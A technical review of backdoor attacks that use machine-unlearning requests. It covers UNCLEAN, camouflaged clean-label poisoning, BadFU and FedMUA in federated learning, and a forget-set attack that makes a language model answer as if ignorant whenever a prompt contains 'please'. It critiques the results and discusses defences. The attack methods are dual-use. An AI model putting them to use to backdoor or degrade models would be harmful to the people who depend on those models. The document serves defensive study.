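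Song and colleagues describe revocation as erasing the traces of an attack, but their main evidence is the fall in ASR. A model that no longer responds to the trigger may still contain signs of it. The owner may also have kept an earlier version of the model, in which the backdoor would still work. The deletion request itself identifies 250 pictures from a single class that all carry the trigger. Revocation would hinder an investigation most if the owner deleted the pictures, the old model and the request log together.

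## Attacks in which the deleted records look ordinary

A deletion request can expose the attacker because it may list the pictures that carry the trigger. Song and colleagues kept every label correct, partly because a request to forget mislabelled pictures would make a provider suspicious. They also wanted few deletions, because a large request could attract attention in an audit. Two other attacks are designed to make the request look ordinary. In one, the attacker asks the owner to delete only clean pictures. In the other, the attacker asks for planted pictures to be deleted, but every label is correct and the attacker submitted every record in the request.

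### Forgetting clean pictures

Marco Arazzi, Antonino Nocera and Vinod P. designed the first attack, UNCLEAN, in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*. The attacker plants a weak malicious signal spread across several classes, so that the trigger only sometimes changes a prediction. Later, the attacker asks for the deletion of the unaltered originals of the poisoned pictures, which come from classes other than the target and carry no trigger.

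Deleting clean pictures can activate a backdoor because a classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. Suppose the attacker's target class is "truck" and the trigger adds 3 points to the truck score of any picture. The invented scores below are for a picture of a cat.

| State of the model | Cat score | Truck score without trigger | Truck score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion | 6 | 1 | 4 |
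| After forgetting some clean cats | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| After a harsher update | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

Before the deletion, the model recognises the cat with or without the trigger. Forgetting clean cats weakens the evidence for "cat" but doesn't change the trigger's 3 points, so the model classifies the triggered picture as a truck and still classifies the plain one as a cat. The link between the trigger and the target class is no stronger than before, but the evidence it has to outweigh is weaker. In the last row, the update is so large that the model classifies even the plain cat as a truck.

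Evidence for this mechanism comes from research on defences. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) raised the loss of backdoored networks on 500 clean images. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch, this erased much of the network's response to ordinary image content but left its response to the trigger almost unchanged. They continued until accuracy was no better than guessing. By then the networks tended to assign clean images to the backdoor class, as in the last row of the table. An owner who grants a deletion request would stop long before that, but the change would be in the same direction.

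The mechanism also suggests that first-order updates are especially exposed. They raise the loss on the forget set directly, which should damage the ordinary features that the model needs to resist the trigger. Full retraining should be much safer, because the new model learns what cats look like from the remaining cat images and the poison is about as weak as it was in the original training. Arazzi and colleagues tested UNCLEAN on five approximate methods but not on any exact method, such as full retraining.

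### How much of the rise is due to the trigger?

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* gives two figures for ASR on CIFAR-10 before the deletion, 28.3 per cent in the main results and 39.1 per cent in a later table. By either figure, the backdoor already worked on more than a quarter of triggered images. ASR on a ResNet reached 83.3 per cent after the deletion. The paper does not state how many records the owner had to delete, and it does not test the trigger on a clean model.

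Zhao and colleagues later ran UNCLEAN as a baseline for their own attack. They tested the original version and a variant whose forget set held only records that had been in the training data. These are their results on CIFAR-10.

| Unlearning method | Forget set | ASR before | ASR after | BA before | BA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | original | 14.3% | 83.5% | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| SISA | trained records only | 15.8% | 76.7% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
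| PUMA | original | 22.8% | 47.4% | 88.0% | 81.6% |
| PUMA | trained records only | 21.3% | 52.3% | 88.8% | 79.4% |
| First-order | original | 22.8% | 41.7% | 88.0% | 70.7% |
| First-order | trained records only | 21.3% | 39.5% | 88.8% | 72.2% |

UNCLEAN did much worse with the two approximate methods than its designers reported. This is not a clean replication, because Zhao and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak baseline and ran every attack under their own rules and settings. The SISA results are very strange for an exact method, including those for Zhao and colleagues' own attack.

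The loss of accuracy makes the first-order results hard to interpret. After the deletion in the original version, the model misclassified 2,934 of 10,000 ordinary test images, or 29.3 per cent. If all of these were images of other classes that the model assigned to the target class, they would make up 32.6 per cent of the 9,000 images used to measure ASR, so a trigger with no effect could have produced an ASR that high. Zhao and colleagues measured 41.7 per cent. The true share of such errors is probably smaller, but it could be considerable, because Li and colleagues observed that damaged models favour the backdoor class. Counting the *untriggered* images of other classes that the updated model assigns to the target would settle the question, but neither paper reports that number.

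### The claim that no defence can stop it

In their introduction, Arazzi and colleagues write that they believe no defence can fully stop an attack whose forget set is unpoisoned, but they do not prove it. There is a good argument for the narrower claim that an owner who searches a forget set of only clean pictures for triggers or wrong labels will find nothing, however good the search is.

However, the poison is still in the training data, and the weak backdoor is in the model before anyone asks for a deletion, so a defence could look for either. The owner could also respond to suspicious requests by retraining from scratch instead of using approximate unlearning, which by the argument above ought to leave the backdoor weak. The paper has no experiment on retraining, so its results cannot support a claim about every defence.

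The paper does test three defences. One of them, I-BAU, uses adversarial training to remove a backdoor from a finished model, and it left UNCLEAN with an ASR of 57 to 71 per cent. When Li and colleagues ran I-BAU against twelve other backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average ASR afterwards was 21.8 per cent and the highest was 51.3 per cent. The settings differ, but UNCLEAN does seem unusually resistant to this defence. However, I-BAU rarely removed the other backdoors completely either, so an attack need not be unusually resistant for I-BAU to fail to "fully stop" it.

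The mechanism behind UNCLEAN can also help the defender. Li and colleagues make the model unlearn clean images to see which class the damaged model falls back on. This identified the attacker's class in every test across ten kinds of backdoor. They then retrain the damaged network in a restricted way that makes it reuse the backdoor's neurons, and remove those neurons from the original model. Average ASR over the twelve attacks fell from 96.3 to 5.0 per cent, while accuracy fell by less than 2 points. They acknowledge that the method struggles when poison makes up 1 per cent of the data or less. A deliberately weak backdoor may be just as hard to find. Still, the belief that no defence can work remains a conjecture, and the experiments behind it did not test the most obvious defence.

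### Correct labels and the attacker's own records

The attack by Zhao and colleagues uses only the attacker's own records, all correctly labeled. Because the labels are correct, the model learns the link between the trigger and the target class only indirectly, and the camouflage has to counteract that link.

The attack uses two small neural networks. The *trigger generator* resembles the one in Song and colleagues' attack, but it is trained to produce faint patterns that have no effect before the deletion and make the victim model classify pictures as the target class afterwards. The attacker adds these patterns to pictures of the target class to make the poison samples.

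The *camouflage generator* adds a second faint pattern to pictures of other classes that already carry a trigger pattern. This second pattern is designed so that training on each picture makes the model ignore the trigger as strongly as possible. Zhao and colleagues use two networks because a single network would have to strengthen and suppress the same association at once. The attacker updates the two networks alternately, simulating both the training and the deletion on a surrogate model in each round.

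The camouflage relies on opposing gradients. Take a picture $x$ with the trigger on it and let $g_b$ be the gradient of the loss when its label is the attacker's class. A training step against $g_b$ would teach the backdoor. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the matching camouflage sample with its correct label. The camouflage generator tries to minimise

$$1+\cos(g_c,g_b),$$

which is zero when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Training on the camouflage sample then pushes the parameters away from the backdoor.

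Under first-order unlearning, this has a second effect. The update *adds* the gradients of the deleted records to the parameters. If $g_c=-k\,g_b$ for some positive $k$, then deleting the camouflage gives

$$\theta'=\theta+\tau\sum g_c=\theta-\tau k\sum g_b.$$

The right side is a training step on triggered pictures with the attacker's label. The owner has in effect trained the model on the mislabelled pictures that the attacker was not allowed to submit. Real gradients are never perfectly opposed, so the effect is weaker in practice, but a first-order deletion can still do more than remove the camouflage.

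### Results for each unlearning method

On CIFAR-10, the attacker planted 500 poison samples (1 per cent of the training set) and 1,500 camouflage samples (3 per cent). The unlearning request covered 250 of the camouflage samples, or one in six. Zhao and colleagues used the same planting rates on ImageNet-10, a set of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, and deleted 150 samples. The results are averages over three runs.

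| Data set | Unlearning method | ASR before | ASR after | BA before | BA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SISA, 2 shards | 8.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PUMA | 13.7% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | First-order | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet-10 | SISA, 2 shards | 10.7% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet-10 | PUMA | 13.8% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-10 | First-order | 14.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 76.5% |

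Before the deletion, Zhao and colleagues' attack had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than any other attack in the comparison. UBA-Inf, which they ran with a clean-label trigger, had a slightly higher ASR after the deletion in some tests, but its ASR was also higher before the deletion. Zhao and colleagues report that their attack still worked when the surrogate and the owner's model had different architectures.

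The method was weaker without the opposing-gradient objective and a related objective that keeps camouflage samples from resembling the target class. With both removed, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 25.5 per cent before the first-order deletion and only 63.8 per cent after it.

With approximate unlearning, accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. An owner would surely notice such a loss after deleting half a per cent of the data. The loss also raises the same doubt as in UNCLEAN, that the update may simply have broken the model.

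### Separating the camouflage from the damage

To address that doubt, Zhao and colleagues ran control experiments, which most papers on these attacks lack. All used CIFAR-10, first-order unlearning and forget sets of the same size. The last row shows the attack itself.

| Planted before training | Records deleted | ASR before | ASR after | BA before | BA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | random clean records | 3.9% | 7.3% | 93.7% | 86.3% |
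| Poison only | random clean records | 60.7% | 83.6% | 92.5% | 85.7% |
| Poison and camouflage | clean originals of the camouflage samples | 12.7% | 36.8% | 93.4% | 86.8% |
| Poison and camouflage | camouflage samples | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 83.2% |

The test on a clean model rules out two explanations for the attack. The clean model assigned only 3.9 per cent of triggered images to the target class, so the trigger is not an adversarial perturbation that works on any network. The figure was still only 7.3 per cent after the deletion, so general damage from unlearning cannot produce the attack without planted data. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points in this test and by 10.1 points in the attack. The 2.7-point difference is specific to the attack, while the rest of the loss comes from the unlearning method and would occur whichever records the owner deleted.

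Before any deletion, 60.7 per cent of triggered images were classified as the target class in the test without camouflage, compared with 12.7 per cent with camouflage. The low starting point is therefore due to the camouflage, not a weak trigger. But deleting random clean records then raised the attack success rate by another 22.9 points and lowered accuracy by 6.8 points. A first-order update evidently strengthens an existing backdoor even when the forget set is unrelated to it.

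Deleting the clean originals of the camouflage samples tests whether the attack depends on the planted patterns or only on image content. This deletion raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 24.1 points and lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Deleting the camouflage samples themselves raised ASR by 75.2 points. The difference of about 51 points is the best estimate of the patterns' contribution, and roughly a third of the 75.2-point rise would have happened without them.

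These two controls are also the best independent evidence for UNCLEAN. In both, the owner unlearned only clean pictures, and a planted backdoor grew stronger by more than 20 points. Liu, Wang and colleagues, however, had found that random deletions weakened their planted backdoor, perhaps because some of the deleted records were poisoned. The effect that Zhao and colleagues measured is real but moderate, and it is far too small to activate a well-hidden backdoor by itself.

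Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on camouflage alone, without poison, and then delete the camouflage, which would have been a useful control. If a first-order deletion acts like training on triggered pictures with the attacker's label, some backdoor might appear even in that model. ASR after the attack was 87.9 per cent, well above the 60.7 per cent of a model that never had camouflage, so the deletion did more than undo the camouflage's suppression of the backdoor.

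### A puzzle about exact unlearning

The controls don't cover SISA, where the results are hardest to explain. After the deletion, 500 poison samples and 1,250 camouflage samples remain in the training data, a ratio of 1 to 2.5. Zhao and colleagues trained models with other ratios, and before any deletion ASR was 21.8 per cent at 1 to 2 and 12.7 per cent at 1 to 3. A model retrained from scratch after the request should therefore have an ASR between about 13 and 22 per cent, but they report 89.0 per cent with SISA.

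The two shards do not explain the gap, because even if all 250 deleted samples came from the same shard, that shard would keep about two camouflage samples for every poison sample. The attacker probably rehearsed with SISA and so used somewhat different triggers, but these would have to be far stronger than the ones in the control experiments to explain the gap.

In the same tests, UNCLEAN's ASR under SISA rose from 15.8 to 76.7 per cent, with no change in accuracy, when the owner deleted a few hundred clean records that had been in the training data. This is also odd, because retraining on almost the same data should give almost the same model. All five attacks and variants in the comparison gained at least 60 points on CIFAR-10 under SISA, including an older clean-label backdoor with crude camouflage. This suggests that something in how the researchers trained or retrained the shards raised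 ASR, whatever the request contained. Deleting random clean records under SISA would test this.

Until someone runs that test, the evidence for this attack covers only first-order unlearning. If the owner retrains from scratch, the attacker would probably have to get nearly all 1,500 camouflage samples deleted. The attacker could then expect an ASR of around 61 per cent, the same as for the model trained on poison alone.

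### Which request would a service grant?

Zhao and colleagues raise the question of who submitted the records, but a simpler check may also stop UNCLEAN. If the poisoned pictures replaced their clean originals in the training data, the originals were never there, and a service that matches each request against its stored records would reject requests to delete them. UNCLEAN would then be a direct attack, even though the originals are genuine pictures.

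If deleted records must have been in the training data, the attacker can comply fairly easily by uploading the clean pictures as well. This rule does little to weaken UNCLEAN. In the variant limited to trained records, ASR after the deletion was within 7 points of the original attack's on CIFAR-10 for every unlearning method, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Zhao and colleagues set themselves a stricter rule, that the attacker must also have submitted the records, but they describe this variant only as limited to trained records. An attacker who contributes enough clean pictures could meet the stricter rule too, though the uploads might then contain telltale pairs of nearly identical images.

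The request in Zhao and colleagues' own attack looks easier to approve. It names 250 correctly labelled pictures from the requester's own account, all of them in the training data, so a clerk who checked ownership and labels would have no reason to refuse. But every picture carries a planted pattern, which a close enough inspection could in principle expose. UNCLEAN's forget set contains no such pattern, so a model owner would have to look for the poison elsewhere. A service that ties uploads to accounts is therefore more exposed to Zhao and colleagues' attack than to UNCLEAN, while one that deletes any matching record without checking who supplied it is exposed to both.

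An owner can grant the request and still decline to deploy the resulting model. At the unlearning rate in these experiments, deleting 250 random records lowered a clean model's accuracy by 7.4 points. Most owners would reject that result and choose a smaller update, which would also move the model less towards the backdoor. Neither paper shows how well the attack would work if the owner first tuned the unlearning method so that an ordinary deletion did no visible harm.

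## A malicious participant in federated learning

An owner who stores the training data can at least inspect the records that a deletion request names. In federated learning, the owner of the model never holds those records. Several participants, such as hospitals or banks, train a shared model while each keeps its own data, and a central server coordinates them in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to every participant.
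2. Each participant trains the model on its own records.
3. Each participant sends back an update, which consists of its new parameters or its gradients.
4. The server combines the updates into the next version of the model.

The server usually averages the participants' updates, weighting each by that participant's share of all the records. In FedAvg, the most common rule, participants train for several epochs between rounds and the server averages their parameters. In FedSGD, participants send gradients after every training step.

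Federated learning removes two obstacles for an attacker. The server cannot check labels, so mislabelled poison is no riskier to use than clean-label poison, and the server has no stored records to compare with a forget set. However, the other participants dilute the attacker's update. If all participants are weighted equally, the attacker contributes a fifth of the average when there are five participants and a thousandth when there are 1,000.

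The dilution is weaker than it sounds. Suppose participant $k$ holds a set $D_k$ of $n_k$ records out of $n$ and sends the average gradient over them. The server then computes

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{z\in D_k}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in D}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

The right side is the gradient that a single owner of all the data would compute, so a planted record has the same weight as in ordinary training. The attacker's influence is limited by the share of the data it contributes. The equality is only approximate when participants take many steps between rounds.

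### How BadFU works

*Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the camouflaged backdoor to federated learning. In its example, a hospital helps train a shared diagnostic model and wants the model to rate the hospital's own X-rays as low-risk if they carry a faint pattern, perhaps to avoid scrutiny from insurers.

The malicious participant adds poison and camouflage samples to its own data, making both without a model, much as the attacker in *ReVeil* does. Lu and colleagues considered matching gradients, but the participant receives a new model every round, and fixed images could not stay matched to every model.

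The participant then trains on all its data in each round and sends the server a single update, in which the effects of the poison and the camouflage largely offset each other. Lu and colleagues say that such updates are indistinguishable from normal ones, although they did not compare the two directly.

When training ends, the participant asks the server to unlearn the camouflage samples. *SCALE* (2026), a paper on federated unlearning, distinguishes requests to leave the federation from requests to forget a whole class or particular samples. BadFU needs a request for particular samples, because unlearning must remove the camouflage but leave the poison. Lu and colleagues tested four ways of carrying out such a request.

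| Method | How the deletion proceeds |
|---|---|
| Full retraining | All participants train a new model, and the requester leaves out the deleted records |
| FedEraser | Participants store their updates during training, and the remaining ones later adjust theirs to approximate a run without the requester |
| FedU | The requester estimates the influence of the deleted records and subtracts it from its own update, while the others train to preserve accuracy |
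| SIFU | The server goes back to a round where a measure of the requester's influence was below a threshold, adds noise and runs a few more rounds |

With full retraining and FedU, the server relies on the requester to carry out the deletion honestly. A participant who can leave out the camouflage can also add new poison. Under full retraining, the request therefore helps the attacker mainly by reopening training on a finished model, and the camouflage helps mainly by keeping the backdoor mostly hidden until then. Lu and colleagues rule out adding new poison by assuming that their attacker follows the protocol and requests deletion only of records on which it really trained.

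### Results with five participants

The experiments had five participants, one of them malicious. Each participant's data came mostly from a few classes, and the attacker's came mostly from the target class. The attacker put the trigger on 1,000 images for MNIST and 850 for CIFAR-10, at most 1.7 per cent of the training data. If the participants held equal amounts of data, the 850 CIFAR-10 images would be 8.5 per cent of the attacker's share. The results below are averages over three runs with FedAvg and the BadNets patch.

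| Data set and network | Unlearning method | ASR before | ASR after | BA before | BA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Full retraining | 24.1% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, small network | FedEraser | 24.1% | 90.4% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| MNIST, small network | FedU | 24.1% | 60.1% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Full retraining | 21.6% | 99.3% | 84.8% | 83.9% |
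| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FedEraser | 21.6% | 90.8% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SIFU | 14.7% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Full retraining | 11.3% | 91.0% | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | FedEraser | 11.3% | 49.2% | 87.5% | 86.7% |

As with a single owner, retraining activated the backdoor most reliably. But the approximate methods reduced accuracy much less here than in most of the earlier attacks, probably because the participants keep training during the deletion. An owner who monitors only accuracy would therefore not notice the attack.

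The backdoor was again only partly hidden before the deletion. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, ASR was 39.6 per cent with equal numbers of poison and camouflage samples, and 26.8 per cent with twice as many camouflage samples. The fainter Blended trigger was less effective on CIFAR-10, reaching an ASR of 70.3 per cent on the ResNet-18 after full retraining.

When an honest participant requested a deletion instead, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.6 to 10.2 per cent with BadNets and hardly changed with Blended. Honest participants' requests therefore do not seem to activate the backdoor.

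Lu and colleagues argue that averaging makes camouflage more effective, because honest updates weaken what remains of the backdoor signal. They did not test this by training a model on the same data pooled in one place. In their experiments, ASR before the deletion fell from about 40 per cent with half as much camouflage as poison to below 20 per cent with twice as much. *ReVeil*, which used similar camouflage in ordinary training, had an ASR of 63.4 per cent with equal amounts of camouflage and poison. The difference fits their argument, but the experiments also used different networks and amounts of poison.

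The attack also worked under FedSGD and under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps each participant's model close to the shared one. Two sets of FedProx results seem to be swapped in the paper, since it gives 97.5 per cent accuracy for CIFAR-10 with BadNets and 83.9 per cent for MNIST with Blended. If so, ASR after FedEraser on CIFAR-10 was about 65 per cent, not the 96 per cent printed.

### Robust averaging and larger federations

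A server can replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to one extreme update. Suppose five participants report changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0 to the same parameter, and the last comes from an attacker. The average is 0.76. The median is 0.2, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is about 0.23.

Neither the median nor the trimmed mean stopped BadFU. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose after the deletion from 6.6 to 96.3 per cent with the median and from 7.2 to 77.0 per cent with the trimmed mean. Before the deletion, the rate was much lower than under plain averaging, so the robust rules helped to hide the backdoor.

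The high ASR afterwards is puzzling, because if the median filters out a participant whose update differs from the others, it should do so more effectively once the camouflage is gone. Lu and colleagues describe these rules as defences during training and don't state which rule or unlearning method the server used for the deletion. The server may have gone back to plain averaging for that step, which the owner could avoid by keeping the robust rule in place. Alternatively, honest updates may vary so much when participants hold different kinds of data that a poisoned one does not stand out. Training with poison but no camouflage under the same rules would help distinguish these explanations.

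Scanning the model with Neural Cleanse also revealed little about the camouflage. Neural Cleanse missed BadFU before the deletion, but it also missed an ordinary backdoor without camouflage and flagged a harmless class in a clean model.

A larger federation may protect the owner better, since one of five participants has far more influence than most outsiders could expect to have. As a baseline for their own attack in *FedMUA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried the attack from *Hidden Poison* in federations of 10 and 20 participants. That baseline almost never worked on MNIST and worked about 20 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. They explain that spreading training over many participants weakens the poison, so the attacker needs more of it.

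Another possible reason for the failure is the way the images were made. *Hidden Poison* relies on gradient matching, which Lu and colleagues rejected for federated learning because the model changes every round. Chen and colleagues' own attack gives more direct evidence about the effect of federation size. With two attackers, it worked well in federations of up to 20 participants but much less well with 60, where the attackers were about 3 per cent of the total.

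Lu and colleagues expect BadFU to extend to federations of many phones or other small devices, but only with stronger poisoning methods, because each device takes part in fewer rounds and a larger number of honest participants counteract the backdoor.

### Further training and complete removal

Lu and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives long training after the deletion. The closest evidence is from SIFU, which runs a few extra rounds and still left an ASR of 85.6 per cent. If the attacker leaves, the backdoor should fade under clean training, as UBA-Inf's did. But a participant who had only some samples deleted can stay and keep renewing the backdoor by training on the poison in every later round.

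Removing the participant's whole contribution should be much more effective. Full retraining without the participant produces a model never exposed to the poison, so the backdoor cannot survive. BadFU includes no such test, and its results for FedEraser are hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues describe FedEraser as imitating training without the requester. That would have removed the poison too, yet ASR rose to 90.8 per cent. They must have adapted the method to remove only the camouflage, but they do not explain how.

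According to *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024), some methods for removing a participant are unsuitable for deleting only part of its data. If a method doesn't need historical training records, the server can treat the deleted records as belonging to an imaginary extra participant and remove that participant. FedEraser is not one of these methods because it needs stored updates.

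Some methods remove an attacker's influence with less computation than retraining. *Federated Unlearning* subtracts a participant's past updates from the model, then uses the old model's predictions to restore accuracy, without any help from the participants. Unlearning with *FedCARE* (2026) reduced a backdoor's attack success rate to zero in the paper's experiments, with a utility score of 79.4 per cent. These results concern the removal of backdoors, not unlearning requests designed to activate them.

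*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) proposes a method for use once the server has detected the malicious participants. The server averages their recent updates to estimate the harm they did, constructs updates that exaggerate that harm, and subtracts them. The server also needs a small clean data set. The method assumes that malicious updates keep pushing in a harmful direction, but in BadFU the camouflage offsets that push until the deletion. Updates stored before the request might therefore give a poor estimate of the backdoor.

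Under complete removal, a hospital that wants the model to forget one patient would lose everything else it had contributed. Two attackers could also get around complete removal if one supplied the poison and the other the camouflage. The second would then leave the federation, and the server would activate the backdoor by removing all of that participant's contributions. Under FedSGD, the gradients add up in the same way whoever sends them, so the camouflage should still work. BadFU has only one attacker and does not test this.

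### Attacks during the unlearning itself

FedMUA, an attack by Chen and colleagues, exploits the fact that the server cannot see the forget set. A bank in a shared credit-rating system wants the model to give another bank's customer a low rating. It finds the records in its own data that most help the model rate that customer correctly, alters their features to resemble the customer's, and submits an unlearning update based on the altered versions. This is a direct attack, and the server cannot use hashes to reject it because the server has no records.

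With two attackers and requests covering 0.3 per cent of the data, FedMUA caused errors on an average of 89 per cent of its targets when participants held similar data, compared with about 4 per cent for ordinary unlearning. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum, a rule that adopts the single local model closest to the others, lowered the success rate by at most 10 percentage points in these tests.

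The attackers' updates were unusually large in the early rounds, so Chen and colleagues tried shrinking outsized updates to a tenth of their size. The attack's success rate fell to 35 per cent on the Purchase data, 15 per cent on MNIST and 58 per cent on CIFAR-10. They did not test an attacker who knows of this defence and tries to keep its updates small.

*Malicious Forgetting*, a paper for the 2026 INFOCOM conference on computer communications, describes an attack that makes fuller use of the attacker's part in the deletion. During training, the malicious participant prepares a small group of network units that respond strongly to the trigger. It then poses as someone concerned about privacy and merges this group into the shared model during the few rounds of unlearning. The reported success rate is up to 99 per cent. The paper also proposes a detector that looks for unusual directions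 in the coordinated unlearning updates, and reports high accuracy. A defence confined to training would miss these updates.

Participants who did not request the deletion may also interfere with it. In *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage*, Sheng, Bao and colleagues consider participants who oppose a deletion because it disrupts training and takes up their time. In *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026), the server stores sums computed from each participant's data. A participant can work out a deleted sum from the server's responses and resubmit it, which reverses the deletion. The attack fails because of numerical error when the deletion is small.

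The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes two defences for the unlearning step: robustFU, which generates conflicting samples and reweights updates to resist hostile requests, and DT-FU, which first tests a deletion on a simulated copy of the system. Such a test would help against BadFU only if the tester could recognise the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

In *Does ‘federated unlearning’ in AI improve data privacy*, Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald (2026) write that few safeguards exist to verify that a request is legitimate. They recommend checking where requests come from, looking for repeated requests and monitoring how the model changes. BadFU would pass the first two checks, since a genuine participant sends a single request about its own data. Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the records in the forget set with benign training data, but in federated learning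 the server has neither.

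## Deletion requests to large language models

The provider of a large language model may still have the training data, unlike the server in federated learning, but retraining such a large model for every deletion request is impractical, so the provider has to adjust the existing model instead. The published attacks on language models exploit that adjustment, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything in the training data.

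### Unlearning as further training

Gradient-based methods are the most widely adopted way to make a language model unlearn, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). The provider fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further, on a forget set $F$ and on a retain set $R$ of text that the model should still handle well. It looks for parameters that minimise

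$$L_f(\theta;F)+\lambda\,L_r(\theta;R),$$

where $\lambda$ balances the two aims. $L_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss. For $L_f$, the provider can use the training loss with its sign reversed, which is called gradient ascent, or gradient difference when combined with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also pushes the model away from the text in the forget set but limits how far it moves from its starting point. A third method, called IDK, trains the model to answer questions from the forget set with "I don't know".

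Requests to language models also differ from those in the image attacks, because the person complaining usually wants the model to forget a person, a book or a topic, and often can't identify the training records involved. Researchers test this kind of forgetting with two question sets. TOFU covers invented authors, whom the model first learns about through fine-tuning, and RWKU covers famous people about whom the model can already answer questions.

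In many proposed systems, the requester writes the forget set. This makes direct attacks, which use altered or invented records, much easier than against an image classifier whose owner stores hashes of the training data. Fine-tuning on a text changes the model even if the model has never seen that text before. A provider could require the submitted text to match its training data exactly, but it would then reject honest requesters who cannot quote the text the model learned from.

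The unlearned model may also be far from what retraining would produce. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing methods suppress a model's answers but leave the knowledge in its hidden representations, the internal numbers from which it computes those answers. Camouflaged attacks on image classifiers worked most reliably under exact retraining, so we can't assume they would work on a language model that has only learned to suppress certain answers.

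### Common words that trigger forgetting

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these attacks, in which the attacker makes the deletion request and controls only the forget set. The attacker aims to make the model worse for everyone by training it to respond as if it doesn't know the answer when a prompt contains an ordinary word such as "please".

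The attack builds on an earlier finding that mentioning the forgotten material makes an unlearned model respond as if it had no knowledge at all. Suppose a model has unlearned a book called *Watermelon on the Moon*. If a user asks who wrote the book and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model may fail to answer either question, although it retains the information about the Eiffel Tower.

The unlearning loss does not specify which words should act as the signal. For a text of words $x_1,\dots,x_T$, gradient ascent minimises

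$$L_f(x,\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\theta).$$

Each term lowers the probability of a word given the words before it. If the text begins "The author of Watermelon on the Moon", one term lowers the probability of "Watermelon" after "The author of", even though those three words could begin a sentence about any book. An attacker who adds the same harmless word to many sentences therefore strengthens its link to forgetting. The retain set may not correct this if the word rarely appears there.

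Ren and colleagues rewrote about a third of the sentences in the forget set, for example by turning a question into "Can you please explain ...". The added words made up 2.13 per cent of the text for TOFU. They then asked two models questions about authors that the models should still know, real authors and general facts, and measured how much of the correct answer the models reproduced. The table gives averages over five runs in which the provider unlearned 10 per cent of TOFU. The last column shows the effect of their remedy, scope-aware unlearning.

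| Model and method | Ordinary questions, no attack | Ordinary questions, attack | "Please" questions, no attack | "Please" questions, attack | "Please" questions, attack and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, gradient difference | 70.2% | 75.2% | 68.3% | 16.0% | 68.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, NPO | 73.4% | 76.5% | 73.2% | 21.7% | 73.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, IDK | 54.9% | 57.4% | 49.6% | 16.4% | 59.6% |
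| Mistral 7B, gradient difference | 42.6% | 37.8% | 40.5% | 5.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral 7B, NPO | 57.3% | 58.4% | 55.6% | 1.2% | 19.8% |
| Mistral 7B, IDK | 49.9% | 51.5% | 43.7% | 19.2% | 37.3% |

A provider who tested the model only on questions without the word would see almost no sign of the attack. But even an honest request of this size lowered LLaMA's score on the ordinary questions by between 20 and 40 points, from 94.0 per cent before any unlearning.

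Results also varied widely between runs. For LLaMA with gradient difference, the average score of 16.0 per cent on "please" questions had a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so the attack must have done much less harm in some runs than in others. For IDK on the same model, the standard deviation was only 3.0 points.

The attack was weaker in the more realistic test on RWKU, where the provider unlearned one celebrity at a time and the added word was "then". The score on questions containing that word fell from 60.7 to 41.5 per cent for LLaMA with gradient difference and from 45.0 to 38.2 per cent with NPO. Mistral's score fell further, from 58.9 to 28.9 per cent with gradient difference. NPO on LLaMA also did less damage when the forget set covered 5 per cent of TOFU instead of 10, perhaps because training took fewer steps. A single small request would probably do less harm than shown in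 the table.

The remedy adds a third term to the unlearning loss. The provider takes a prompt $x_f$ from the forget set, joins it to an ordinary prompt $x$ from the retain set, and trains the model to give the correct answer $y$ to the ordinary one:

$$\eta\;\ell\big(y \mid x_f\oplus x,\ \theta\big).$$

Here $\oplus$ joins one text to the end of another, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the term. The model learns to answer normal questions even when a signal to forget is nearby, and the provider doesn't have to identify which words the attacker chose.

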